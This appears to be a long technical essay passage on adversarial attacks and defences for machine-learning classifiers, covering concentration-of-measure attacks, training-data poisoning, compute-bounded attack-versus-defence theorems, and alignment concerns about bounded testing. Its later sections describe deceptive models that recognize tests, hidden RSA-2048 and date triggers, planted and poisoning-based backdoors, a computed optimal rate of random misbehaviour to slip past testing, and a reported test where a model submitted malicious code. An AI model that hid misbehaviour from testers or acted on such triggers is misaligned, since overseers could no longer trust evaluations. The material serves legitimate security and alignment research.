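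This failure set has an obvious pattern, but the attack doesn't need one. The attacker goes through the bits from left to right and keeps track of the chance that the classifier would fail if the remaining bits were random. To estimate this chance, the attacker fills in the remaining bits at random many times and counts the failures. At each bit, the attacker follows these rules, where τ is a small threshold:

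- If some value of the bit would raise the chance of failure by at least τ, choose that value.
- If the bit's actual value would lower the chance by at least τ, replace it with a value that doesn't lower it.
- Otherwise, leave the bit alone.

After the last bit, the chance of failure is either 0 or 1, so the attack succeeds if the chance never falls to 0. Each bit that the attacker leaves alone moves the chance by less than τ and is about as likely to raise it as to lower it. Like the steps of a random walk, these moves mostly cancel out, so their total effect over n bits is only about τ√n. If τ is somewhat smaller than the initial error rate divided by √n, that is rarely enough to bring the chance down to 0. Each change the attacker makes raises the chance by at least about τ on average, and the chance can't exceed 1, so the attacker makes at most about 1/τ changes.

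The constants in the bound matter at realistic input sizes. The average number of changes is bounded by (2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ))), where μ is the initial error rate, ρ is the target error rate and n is the input length. For n = 10,000, raising the error rate from 10% to 99% could take about 4,600 changes, nearly half the input.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) greatly improved this by having the attacker look at how much each bit multiplies the chance of failure, instead of how much it adds. Apart from small estimation errors, the attack needs at most √(2n·ln(1/μ)) changes on average. For n = 10,000, that is about 118 for a classifier that errs half the time, 215 for one that errs 10% of the time, and 526 for one that errs once in a million inputs.

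The attack needs the correct label of every random input it tries, which for images could mean asking a person about each one. Some of those inputs must also be failures, so the attack takes longer when the initial error rate is lower. At an error rate of one in a million, the attacker needs about a million random inputs to see one failure. At 2^-50, the rate in the earlier example of failures hidden behind a one-way function, the attack is no better than trial and error. On product distributions, testers should therefore assume that if random testing can find a failure, an attacker can almost always cause one.

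Small random alterations of x are a poor substitute for this attack. In the example with 5,064 ones, flipping 100 random bits usually changes the number of ones by about 10, and fewer than one attempt in a billion raises it by 64. Etesami and colleagues prove that attackers who choose all their queries in advance, or who query only points near x, can need exponentially many queries. A tester who tries only slight alterations of natural inputs may therefore miss nearby failures that an attacker can find by also testing inputs far from x.

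These attacks don't contradict the signature result, because signed inputs don't come from a product distribution. Changing one coin flip leaves the others as plausible as before, but changing one pixel of a signed image invalidates its signature.

The pixels of ordinary photographs aren't independent either, and Etesami and colleagues say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. For the published version of their paper, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) also changed "strong barriers" in the abstract to "some barriers" and specified that the result on altered test inputs holds for particular kinds of input space. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the lowest error rate under attack that concentration allows on standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. In most settings, the best robustly trained classifiers had error rates far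 above these estimates, so concentration alone doesn't explain their failures.

### Poisoned training data

The same method works better against training data, because the examples in a training set are usually independent. Each example can serve as one coordinate, even if its pixels are closely related, so the theorem holds for any distribution of images.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody consider an attacker who wants some bad outcome of training, such as a classifier that mislabels a particular photograph. If this happens in a constant fraction of training runs, a polynomial-time attacker can make it happen in nearly all of them by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples. The replacements all have correct labels, so checking the labels wouldn't expose the attack. The attacker can decide whether to replace each example as it arrives, without first seeing the whole training set.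 With 10,000 examples and a bad outcome in 10% of runs, the improved bound again gives about 215 replacements.

This attack runs in polynomial time but can still require a lot of computation. To estimate the chance of a bad outcome, the attacker has to complete the training set at random and train a classifier on it, many times for each example. With 10,000 examples, even 100 completions per example, which is too few for accurate estimates, would mean a million training runs. On one machine, these would take about twelve days if each run took a second, and more than 80,000 years if each took a month. A limit on the number of steps could therefore exclude this attack on a large model, even though a limit to polynomial time would allow it.

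### When the learner lacks the compute

Another group of results also uses cryptography to explain harmful alterations, but in these the learner lacks computing power. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) ask why all known image classifiers are vulnerable. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, or learning one takes too many examples or too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet. They show that computation could be the obstacle by constructing tasks where a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but no efficient learner can find it.

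One of their tasks uses a pseudorandom generator with a trapdoor, a secret that lets anyone who has it recognize the generator's outputs. Inputs in one class are a 0 followed by a pseudorandom string, and inputs in the other are a 1 followed by a truly random string. A classifier can label every natural input correctly by reading the first bit. But an attacker can set that bit to 0 on every input, and the classifier then has to distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones. A classifier with the trapdoor can do this, but no efficient learner can work out the trapdoor from examples.

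The attack changes at most one bit and takes almost no computation, so limiting the attacker's compute wouldn't help. In the signature construction, by contrast, the defender's work is easy and the attacker has to forge a signature. A tester told that a classifier's vulnerability "comes from computational hardness" therefore needs to know whether the hard computation is the attacker's or the defender's.

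*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) notes that the efficient classifier with the trapdoor tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits, because it has to try every combination of changes. The paper uses error-correcting codes to construct tasks where an efficient classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but learning any useful robust classifier is still infeasible if one-way functions exist. It also constructs tasks where robust classifiers exist but none is efficient. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) gives a simple example of this, where the task is to distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones without a first bit to help. There are so few pseudorandom strings that an unbounded classifier could recognize even altered ones, but no efficient classifier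 does noticeably better than guessing.

Garg and colleagues combine both kinds of hardness by adding signatures to a task that no efficient learner can learn robustly. An unbounded attacker then almost always defeats any classifier that an efficient learner produces. But the task has a classifier that errs no more often against efficient attackers than on natural inputs.

### From signed inputs to photographs

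We may learn little about image classifiers from these constructions, because ordinary photographs don't carry signatures. Garg and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their example is "ad hoc" and reply that there was previously no provable evidence that computational hardness could help at all with robust learning. They also argue that more natural tasks might benefit, because the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with the input's size.

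The constructions show that an attacker cannot always find the small alterations that exist. The number of possible alterations is much weaker evidence that the search is hard. An efficient attacker succeeds on product distributions, such as a series of independent coin flips, even though there are about 10^242 ways to choose 100 flips from 10,000, as many as there are ways to choose 100 pixels from 10,000. A large search space protects a classifier only if nothing guides the search, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether this can be true for a natural task such as image classification.

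Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield one-way functions. They would find it very surprising if natural image tasks did so, and they suggest that efficient methods for learning robust image classifiers may exist but haven't been found yet. But if natural images don't give rise to hard problems, limited compute may not stop attackers from finding most of the harmful alterations that exist. This second inference is shakier because the hard problem could come from the trained network instead of the images. A network with millions of weights might be hard to search even if photographs are simple.

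If computational hardness does protect some existing classifiers, current certificates can't show it, because they are designed for attackers with unlimited compute. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates for attackers with limited compute, which might give stronger guarantees for defences that already seem to resist attack.

Designers could also add signatures to real data, for example by having cameras sign their photographs. An ordinary signature becomes invalid after any change to the photograph, including harmless compression. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that remain valid after small changes to the signed message. These would survive compression, but a classifier that relied on them would also accept an attacker's small changes. To avoid being fooled by them, the classifier would have to recover the signed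 original and label that instead. Signatures also don't help if the attacker changes the scene before it is photographed, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign, because the camera will sign the resulting photograph.

Even for signed inputs, the guarantee holds only if the attacker is limited in both alterations and compute. The construction lets anyone create a new pair of keys, so an attacker who may submit any input can take an image that h mislabels and sign it with a new key, without forging a signature.

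## How the balance of compute between attacker and defender decides the outcome

A signed image is safe because checking a signature takes far less computation than forging one. Most tasks have no such asymmetry, so the outcome may depend on how much computation each side can use. "Polynomial time" is too coarse to describe this balance. If an attacker performs n² steps and a defender performs n⁴, both run in polynomial time, but at n = 1,000 the defender does a million times as much work. Swapping the step counts gives the attacker the same lead, and both still run in polynomial time. The SAT theorem also depended on the balance of compute, because its generator needed enough time to simulate the solver.

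In their MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) advise preparing for an adversary who uses the worst possible strategy but has limited time. Predicting who wins also requires a limit on the defender. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) measures both sides by circuit size, because its result depends on the difference between S gates and √S gates. It proves that every learnable classification task has at least one of an attack that fools all defenders, a defence, or a watermark, which is a hidden behaviour that lets whoever trained a model prove it is theirs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025; current version October 2026) shows that every such task has at least one of the first two.

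### Who commits first

The attacker and defender know what kind of task they face, but the exact input distribution and correct labels are chosen at random, and both sides can learn about them only by drawing labelled examples. Without this random choice, a circuit could have the answers built in. The attacker may send any input, however unusual. The defender returns an answer and a flag showing whether it finds the input suspicious. A wrong answer still counts as an error if the input is flagged, but an attack is detectable if the defender flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones.

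The three protocols differ in who commits first and what the other side sees:

- Transferable attack: the attacker commits first, without seeing any model, and sends an input. The defender may then do anything within its compute limit, including training a new model. The attack succeeds if every such defender often answers wrongly and flags the attacker's inputs about as often as natural ones.
- Adversarial defence: the defender commits first. It publishes a trained model and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps a private string, such as the random choices the rule uses. The attacker studies the model and the rule, then sends an input, and the published model answers it. The model must be accurate on natural inputs. Against every attacker within the limit, either the model must answer mostly correctly or the rule must flag the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones.
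- Active defence: the defender trains and publishes as before, but once the input arrives, it can draw more examples and compute a fresh answer to replace the published model's. The fresh answers must also be accurate on natural inputs.

A transferable attack must make defenders fail and also avoid detection, and either is usually easy alone. An attacker can make defenders fail by sending inputs unlike anything natural, but the defenders can flag those inputs. It can avoid detection by forwarding natural inputs, but the defenders answer those correctly.

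### Why the absence of an attack isn't a defence

If a task has no transferable attack, every attack procedure fails against some defender. That defender may be different for each attack, whereas an adversarial defence has to withstand every attack.

Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. One player's lack of a throw that beats everything doesn't mean the other has one, and whoever has to announce a throw first loses. But a player who announces only the probabilities, one third for each throw, and then picks at random does as well moving first as moving second. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, has optimal random strategies of this kind. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss apply this theorem to a game in which the players choose circuits.

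### The quadratic-gap theorem

Suppose that circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn a classification task, and that running the learned model takes at most S gates. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that at least one of these exists:

- a transferable attack of size O(S) that beats every defender of size well below √S
- an adversarial defence of size O(S) that holds against every attacker of size well below √S.

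Suppose S = 10^24, so √S = 10^12, and logarithms are to base 2. If the learner fits into about 3.1 billion gates, then either an attack with around 10^24 gates beats every defender with up to 12.5 billion gates, or a defence with around 10^24 gates holds against every attacker with up to 9.4 billion. The winning side has roughly 10^14 times as many gates as its opponents.

How thoroughly the attack or the defence wins depends on an error parameter ε. With ε = 1%, the attack makes every small defender answer at least 10% of the attack's inputs wrongly, while the flag rates on attacks and on natural inputs differ by less than one percentage point. With 99% probability, the defence's published model errs on fewer than 1% of natural inputs. Against any small attacker, either the model errs on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the flag rates on the attacker's inputs and on natural inputs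 differ by at least 0.005 percentage points.

If the rule flags about 10% of natural inputs, a defender would need around 140 million inputs from the same attacker to distinguish a difference that small from chance. The guarantee is about rates, so the defender can't use it to determine whether any particular input is an attack. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss state the theorem for inputs sent one at a time, and note that the number of inputs the attacker sends in a batch can affect whether an attack or a defence exists.

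Their guarantees are still much stronger than those the earlier paper implies. A watermark can serve as a transferable attack, so the earlier result also leads to a choice between attack and defence. But if the earlier paper's attack causes the same 10% error rate, the rate at which defenders flag the attacker's inputs may differ from the natural rate by up to 80 percentage points, which would expose most attacks.

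### Where the quadratic gap comes from

The proof sets up a game with an enormous payoff table. Each row is an attacker circuit, each column is a defender circuit, and all of them have size well below √S. For ε = 1%, the defender's score is essentially

P/0.9 + Δ/0.01,

where P is the probability that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly and Δ is the difference between its flag rates on attacks and on natural inputs. The attacker wants a low score and the defender a high one. By von Neumann's theorem, the game has a value, the score that results when both sides randomize optimally.

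An optimal strategy might mix so many circuits that no circuit of reasonable size could carry it out. But Lipton and Young proved that a nearly optimal strategy needs only a number of circuits proportional to the logarithm of how many the opponent can choose from. There are around s^s circuits of size s, so a mixture of about s log s is enough. Each has s gates, so the whole mixture has about s² log s gates, which is why the winner needs roughly the square of its opponents' size.

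If the value of the game is below 1, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. Every small defender scores below 1 against it, so P is below 90% and Δ is below one percentage point.

If the value is at least 1, the defender has a good mixture, B. But B answers only after seeing the input, whereas an adversarial defence has to publish its model first. The defender gets round this as follows:

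1. Train an ordinary model f and publish it.
2. Toss a coin and keep the result private, along with B's random choices.
3. On heads, flag an input if B would flag it. On tails, flag it if B's answer differs from f's.

B also scores well against an attacker who has seen f. Because f comes from a small learner, the learner and the attacker together make a circuit small enough to be one of the game's rows.

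With ε = 1%, B is right on at least 89.1% of natural inputs and disagrees with f on at most about 12.9% of them. If an attacker makes f err on 25% of its inputs while B's own flag rate barely changes, B must still label at least 88.2% of these inputs correctly to keep its score up. B is then wrong on at most 11.8% of the attacker's inputs, so f is wrong and B is right on at least 13.2%. They therefore disagree more often than on natural inputs, and the flag rate on tails goes up.

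This step requires each input to have a single correct label. If B and f disagree about whether a picture shows a cat, at least one of them is wrong. But two different translations of the same sentence may both be good, so disagreement doesn't imply an error. The defender also can't check the answers directly, because it has only examples to learn from.

The proof gives no practical way to find the winning circuits. For S = 10^24, the table has about 2^(4 × 10^11) rows, and nobody could write it down or solve the game. The O(S) also hides a large constant. For ε = 1%, the formula gives more than 10^20 circuits of 12.5 billion gates each, or over 10^30 gates in total. That is closer to the cube of the opponents' size than to its square. A smaller mixture might work, but the proof doesn't provide one.

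The theorem is less encouraging than Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss suggest. They call it good news either way, because either a defence exists and people can use it, or no defender within the compute limit could succeed and there is no point in trying harder. But a defence that nobody can find is useless, and a transferable attack rules out only defenders within the limit, so its existence may be a reason to give the defender more compute. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* suggests as a rule of thumb that, against an attacker with budget T, a budget of about T² is enough to build a defence if one exists, and that failure at T² is evidence of a transferable attack. That evidence is weak unless the defender tried something close to the best strategy, which the theorem doesn't identify.

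### Tasks that one side wins at almost any budget

On some tasks, extra compute hardly helps the losing side. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct one where the attacker wins, using public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Each natural input has three parts:

(public key, bit y, encryption of y).

The correct label is whatever the third part decrypts to. On natural inputs this always equals the visible bit, so a model that just reads the bit makes no errors on them.

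The attacker copies the public key from a natural input, picks two independent random bits, shows one and encrypts the other. The visible bit carries no information about the label. No defender of polynomial size can guess the label noticeably better than chance or tell whether the two bits match, since either would break the encryption. The attacker needs almost no computation, because it chose the encrypted bit itself.

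A mail filter has a similar problem with a malicious program in an encrypted archive, but it can at least flag archives it can't open. Here every natural input also contains an encrypted part, so a defender that flagged encryption would flag every natural input as well.

A variant turns any classification task into one with a transferable attack. It attaches an encrypted bit to each input and reverses the correct label when the bit is 1. Natural inputs always have a 0. A photograph of a cat with an encrypted 1 attached would then have the correct label "dog". A small change to a task is therefore enough to allow such an attack, but no real image task has a rule that reverses labels in this way.

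The earlier paper gives an example in which the attacker has less compute than the defender and still wins. Inputs are points on a circle, and an unknown line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted points, which require encrypted answers. The encryption is fully homomorphic, meaning anyone can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a defender can answer the encrypted inputs too.

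The attacker needs on the order of 100 examples to reach an error rate of 1%. It then picks points close to its own estimate of the boundary and encrypts them. A defender with on the order of 10,000 steps can reduce its error rate only to about 0.1%. All its remaining mistakes lie near the true boundary, where the attacker is aiming, so the defender gets about 10% of the encrypted attack points wrong. The attacker also sends ordinary unencrypted points half of the time, to match the natural mix, so the overall error rate is about 5%, or fifty times the defender's usual rate. Encryption hides that so many points are near the boundary. However, an answer has many valid encryptions, so this isn't classification in the sense of the theorem.

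Głuch and colleagues also prove that cryptography is unavoidable in such examples. If a transferable attack works on defenders with at least as much compute as the attacker, then natural inputs and attack inputs differ substantially, but no defender within the compute limit can tell them apart. Pairs of distributions like this are a basic ingredient of cryptography. The result doesn't cover attackers with much more compute than the defenders, so an attacker with a quadratic advantage may not need any cryptographic structure in the task.

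In other tasks the defender wins, even against unbounded attackers. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers up to a million, and the label is 1 for numbers at or above an unknown threshold and 0 for the rest. Among the defender's training examples, the largest number labelled 0 is 499,700 and the smallest labelled 1 is 500,400. Any model that puts the threshold in this gap can be wrong only about numbers inside it. The defender keeps its examples private and flags every number in the gap, which covers about 0.07% of natural inputs and every input that fools the model. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss extend this method to other classes of rules. The defender must be able to quickly find rules that fit its examples, and those rules must rarely disagree on natural inputs.

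### A generative task with neither an attack nor a defence

In a generative task, such as translation or writing code, an input can have many valid answers. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in compute is slightly less than quadratic.

The task is based on one long calculation whose steps must be done in order, so extra processors barely speed it up. An input at level ℓ contains the state of the calculation after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted, which hides their level. Level ℓ occurs in natural inputs with probability 2^-ℓ, so levels above 100 almost never occur.

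A defender with S steps for training can run the calculation for nearly S steps and store a few of the states. Its published model answers a question by returning a stored state that is far enough ahead. This works on almost all natural inputs, including encrypted ones, because the encryption is again fully homomorphic.

The attacker uses the model's answers against it:

1. Take a natural input at a low level.
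2. Encrypt it under a key whose secret half the attacker holds, run the model on it, decrypt the answer and check the proof.
3. If the answer is valid, use it as the next question and return to step 2.
4. When the model fails, encrypt that question afresh and send it.

Each valid answer raises the level by at least √ℓ, so about 2√S rounds are enough to get past everything the training computed. For S = 10^24, that is about two trillion runs of the model. The model must fail during these rounds, and it cannot detect from an encrypted question that the level is unusually high. The attacker sends unencrypted natural inputs half of the time to keep the flag rate unchanged, and the model still errs on at least about a quarter of its inputs.

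An active defence succeeds on the same task because it doesn't need to prepare for every level. It takes the state in the question it receives and continues the calculation for √ℓ steps, under encryption if necessary. The attacker and the training together don't have enough compute to push the calculation much beyond S steps, so the active defence never needs much more than √S steps, or a trillion. Publishing a model lets the attacker benefit from the training computation with little computation per query, but simulating the active defence gives no such benefit because the attacker has to compute every step forward itself.

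Because this response uses no secrets and nothing from training, a small defender can use it to defeat every attacker of size up to about S, so the task has no transferable attack. The iterated attack also rules out an adversarial defence.

The comparison depends on the published model needing little compute to run, with well under √S gates. A published model that could spend a trillion steps on each input could run the active defence itself. The result therefore shows the value of computation on the actual input, which takes more compute per query than the published model uses.

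For classification, an active defence can't achieve anything comparable, because a defender could turn any active defence into an ordinary one of about the same total size. It would put the extra computation into its published flagging rule and flag inputs on which the result differs from the model's answer. This doesn't work when a question has many valid answers, because a different answer doesn't show that the model is wrong.

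A second construction replaces steps of calculation with digital signatures, which a defender can get only from examples. A defender that trains on K examples can't publish a robust model, but it can answer an input by drawing about √K fresh examples after the input arrives.

These constructions need strong assumptions. The task based on a long calculation requires that the calculation resist parallel shortcuts on typical instances. It also requires proofs that anyone can update one step at a time, and fully homomorphic encryption in which any name can serve as a public key. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss say they wanted to demonstrate the limitation, not to minimize the assumptions. The first assumption is also why the gap falls short of quadratic. If parallel circuits could reduce a calculation of T steps to a depth of about T^0.9, the small defender would need around S^0.56 steps, or 2 ×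 10^13 in the example, even before accounting for smaller factors.

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan tell their students that, under cryptographic assumptions, checking a prompt against a safety policy requires computation at inference time. The generative task supports the narrower claim that some tasks require such computation. The active defence in that task is a separate calculation that ignores the trained model, so it isn't a close analogue of a language model that reasons for longer before it answers. For language models, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits, under cryptographic assumptions, on what efficient prompt filters can detect.

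### Budgets less than a square apart

The theorem compares exponents, so a large ratio between the budgets may not be enough. Suppose an attacker can use 10^20 gates and a defender can use 10^23, a thousand times as many. The theorem doesn't apply, because 10^23 is far less than 10^40, the square of the attacker's budget. Once the logarithm is included, the defender would need about 4 × 10^44 gates.

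Real defenders can't reach that. Even the billion machines in the earlier example, running for a century, would perform only about 3 × 10^27 steps. If one gate counts as one step and the hidden constant is ignored, a defence of that size has a guarantee against attackers that use up to about 4.5 × 10^11 steps. A single machine running at a billion steps a second performs that many in less than eight minutes.

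Realistic attackers and defenders are therefore almost always in the range that the theorem leaves open. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss don't know whether every classification task has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence in that range. For generative tasks, they don't know whether a quadratic advantage, or any polynomial one, guarantees that at least one of the two exists.

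## Failures that testers cannot trigger but the world can

Testers have to keep up with everyone and everything that supplies a system's inputs while it is in use, not just a single attacker. If the world eventually produces inputs that testers couldn't, a system can pass every test and still fail. This is the main objection to bounded testing raised by researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

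### The RSA-2048 example

The best-known example comes from Paul Christiano, who imagines a model that checks every input for the factors of RSA-2048 and behaves badly only if it finds them. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Evan Hubinger discusses the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* as a hard case for adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train the model to handle them.

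The argument has four premises:

1. The model can check for the factors cheaply.
2. Testers can't produce the factors.
3. Somebody will probably publish the factors while the model is in use, and they will reach the model.
4. A model like this could actually come about.

The check takes one multiplication, so it adds almost no computation. Understanding the model perfectly doesn't make a tester any better at finding a failing input, because knowing that the input must contain the factors doesn't reveal them. However, that tester could reject the model without ever making it fail. The example therefore shows a weakness in tests that need a failing input, but not in every way of examining a model.

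The example is compatible with Levin's argument that real inputs come from efficient processes. Some process will have computed the factors before they reach the model, but it may have had better hardware, better algorithms or twenty more years than the testers. A bound that covers the world has to include all the computation that will happen while the model is in use, and testers can't perform that computation in advance.

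The dangerous triggers are those that take more computation to find than testers have but less than the world will have. Some triggers take more than even the world will have. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center mentions inputs that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros. If the string has 512 bits and the hash function has no weakness, finding such an input takes about 2^512 attempts. This is far beyond the century's budget of 2^91 steps, so testers can safely ignore this failure.

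That range shifts over time. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest publicly factored RSA challenge number had 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that people using AI coding agents factored an 862-bit number on September 3 and an 896-bit one on September 19. A model that failed only when given the factors of the 896-bit number could have passed every test in August and failed a month later.

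RSA-2048 is still far from being factored. By the usual formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring records, the 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as the 829-bit one, and RSA-2048 takes roughly 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit number. A better algorithm or a large quantum computer would reduce the work needed, and testers might get no warning.

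The weakest premise is that such a model could arise. The check never fires during training, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it, and a network is unlikely to acquire it by accident, but somebody could plant it deliberately. Alignment researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, where a model with goals of its own behaves well during training so that its developers will deploy it. Such a model needs a sign that training is over, and testers can't fake the factors of RSA-2048. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests that a deceptive model might pick a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve.

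### Tests that the model recognizes

A deceptive model doesn't need number theory to tell a test from real use if it has an easier way. Hubinger points out that any condition will do if it is easier to check than to produce. In one of Hilton's examples, a model looks for clues to the current year and behaves normally before 2032 and completely differently from then on. Testers could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but other details wouldn't fit, and a capable model might notice.

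To rule this out, testers need test inputs that the model itself can't distinguish from deployment inputs. Let T be the distribution of test inputs and D the distribution of inputs in real use. The advantage of a yes-or-no computation A is

|Pr[A(x) = yes, with x from T] − Pr[A(x) = yes, with x from D]|.

Suppose that no computation about as large as the model and its output-judging program combined can distinguish T from D with an advantage above δ. Then the model's failure rates on T and D differ by at most δ, because checking whether the model fails on x is one of those computations. Cryptographers require the same of a pseudorandom generator, except that here the observer is the tested system.

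This demand is hard to meet because δ has to be smaller than the failure rate that matters. Suppose a clue appears in one real input out of 10,000 and never appears in a test. The two distributions are then almost identical, but the model can fail every time the clue appears, and no test will show it. The demand also gets harder to meet as models improve, since a more capable model can detect smaller differences.

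Some evidence suggests that newer models recognize tests more often. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the Institute ran the scenario on newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. The drop in attacks might therefore reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. However, if the model attacked only because it thought nothing was at stake, telling it that its target was a real, unrelated person should have lowered the attack rate. It did not, though the model may not have believed what it was told.

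To estimate δ from what a model says about being tested, testers would have to compare how often it calls an input a test during tests and in real use, because a model that calls every input a test can't tell tests from real use. Christiano is already pessimistic, writing in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are fully aware when they are under evaluation, and that a model whose only goal was to be deployed widely would do whatever made it look aligned.

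Even perfect imitation of real inputs would leave a risk. Hubinger considers a model that can't distinguish tests from real use and misbehaves at random, in the hope that the first time comes after testing. Suppose there are n tests and m uses, and the model behaves well with probability p each time. It then gets through testing and misbehaves at least once in use with probability

p^n × (1 − p^m).

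Suppose a model cannot tell tests from real use and behaves well on each input with independent probability p. The chance that it passes n tests and then misbehaves at least once in m uses is p^n(1 − p^m), which is largest when p^m = n/(n + m). With a million tests and a billion uses, the model's best strategy is to misbehave on about one input in 145 million. Testers would have less than a 1% chance of catching it, and it would almost certainly misbehave in use. With a million tests and only a thousand uses, even the best strategy would succeed less than 0.04% of the time. Realistic tests therefore give strong protection only when they greatly outnumber the uses that matter.

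### Triggers that only their maker can produce

Nobody can produce the RSA-2048 trigger yet, but someone planting a trigger can use a product of two primes they already know. Bounded adversaries that may hold secret keys as advice include this attacker, so the model fails the requirement, but testers can't discover the failure by trying inputs.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in a model that no efficient tester can distinguish from an honestly trained one by querying it. For some kinds of model, efficient testers can't tell the difference even if they read all the weights.

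Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers who only poison the training data can't get this protection. Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier, V. An attack is poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels of examples drawn from some distribution. The network's design, its initial weights and the random choices made in training must not depend on V. The backdoor would have cryptographic protection if both of these held:

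- The attacker can install V in polynomial time, so that the model reacts to most triggers and ignores most other inputs.
- No polynomial-time defender can reconstruct V to the same accuracy from labelled examples, except with negligible probability.

These conditions contradict each other. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the attacker's training procedure on them and check whether the resulting model reacts to a new input. This check predicts V as accurately as the attacker's model implements it. If a secret key makes V impossible to learn, as with a pseudorandom function, the model can't learn V from the poisoned examples either.

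Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. With an easy verifier, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With a hard verifier, the model had to multiply the 16 numbers by secret weights, add the products and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Given 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models recognized the easy triggers in new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. With the hard verifier, both sides did about as well as guessing. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

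The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative triggers with correct labels, perhaps from an earlier attack. Testers usually have none. If the trigger is a random string of 20 letters, a few labelled examples would reveal it, but a tester without any would have to guess among about 2 × 10^28 strings.

Access to the weights may help. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko used an existing method called Piccolo to search the model for likely triggers. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels from the start. For ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

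The theorem also doesn't apply when attackers edit the weights, rig the random choices in training or optimize the poisoned inputs against a secret key. As Kaneko notes, the constructions by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir don't rely on poisoned labels. The theorem doesn't cover a deceptive model whose trigger nobody planted, either.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies a defender who has no labelled triggers. The attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and leaves the function the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

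An efficient defence against a hidden trigger provably exists if the suspect function comes from an efficiently learnable class. The defender can label random inputs with the function, train a copy on them and compare the two on the input in question. The random inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy is likely to give the answer the function gave before it was modified, and the disagreement exposes the trigger. This defence runs when the trigger arrives, so it could stop a failure that no test had found.

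For polynomial-size circuits in general, there is provably no efficient defence if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does on each input. Neural networks can imitate circuits, so the negative result applies to them in the worst case. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks this hard to defend.

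### Describing an input instead of producing it

Testers who can't write down a failing input may still be able to describe one. In relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, the adversary provides a description called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. Christiano wants it to be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input that exposes a bad model.

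Some descriptions are unfair. Every model fails on "an input that makes this model cause a disaster", because the description says so. Christiano would exclude descriptions like this. Hubinger instead takes account of how likely each one is to apply, and estimates the risk from a description α as

Pr[an input in use fits α] × Pr[the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α].

If the factors of RSA-2048 had a 10% chance of turning up in use and the model had a 90% chance of misbehaving when they did, the risk would be 9%. With the unfair description, the model is certain to misbehave on any input that matches, but if the model is safe, the chance of such an input turning up is tiny, so a safe model gets almost no penalty.

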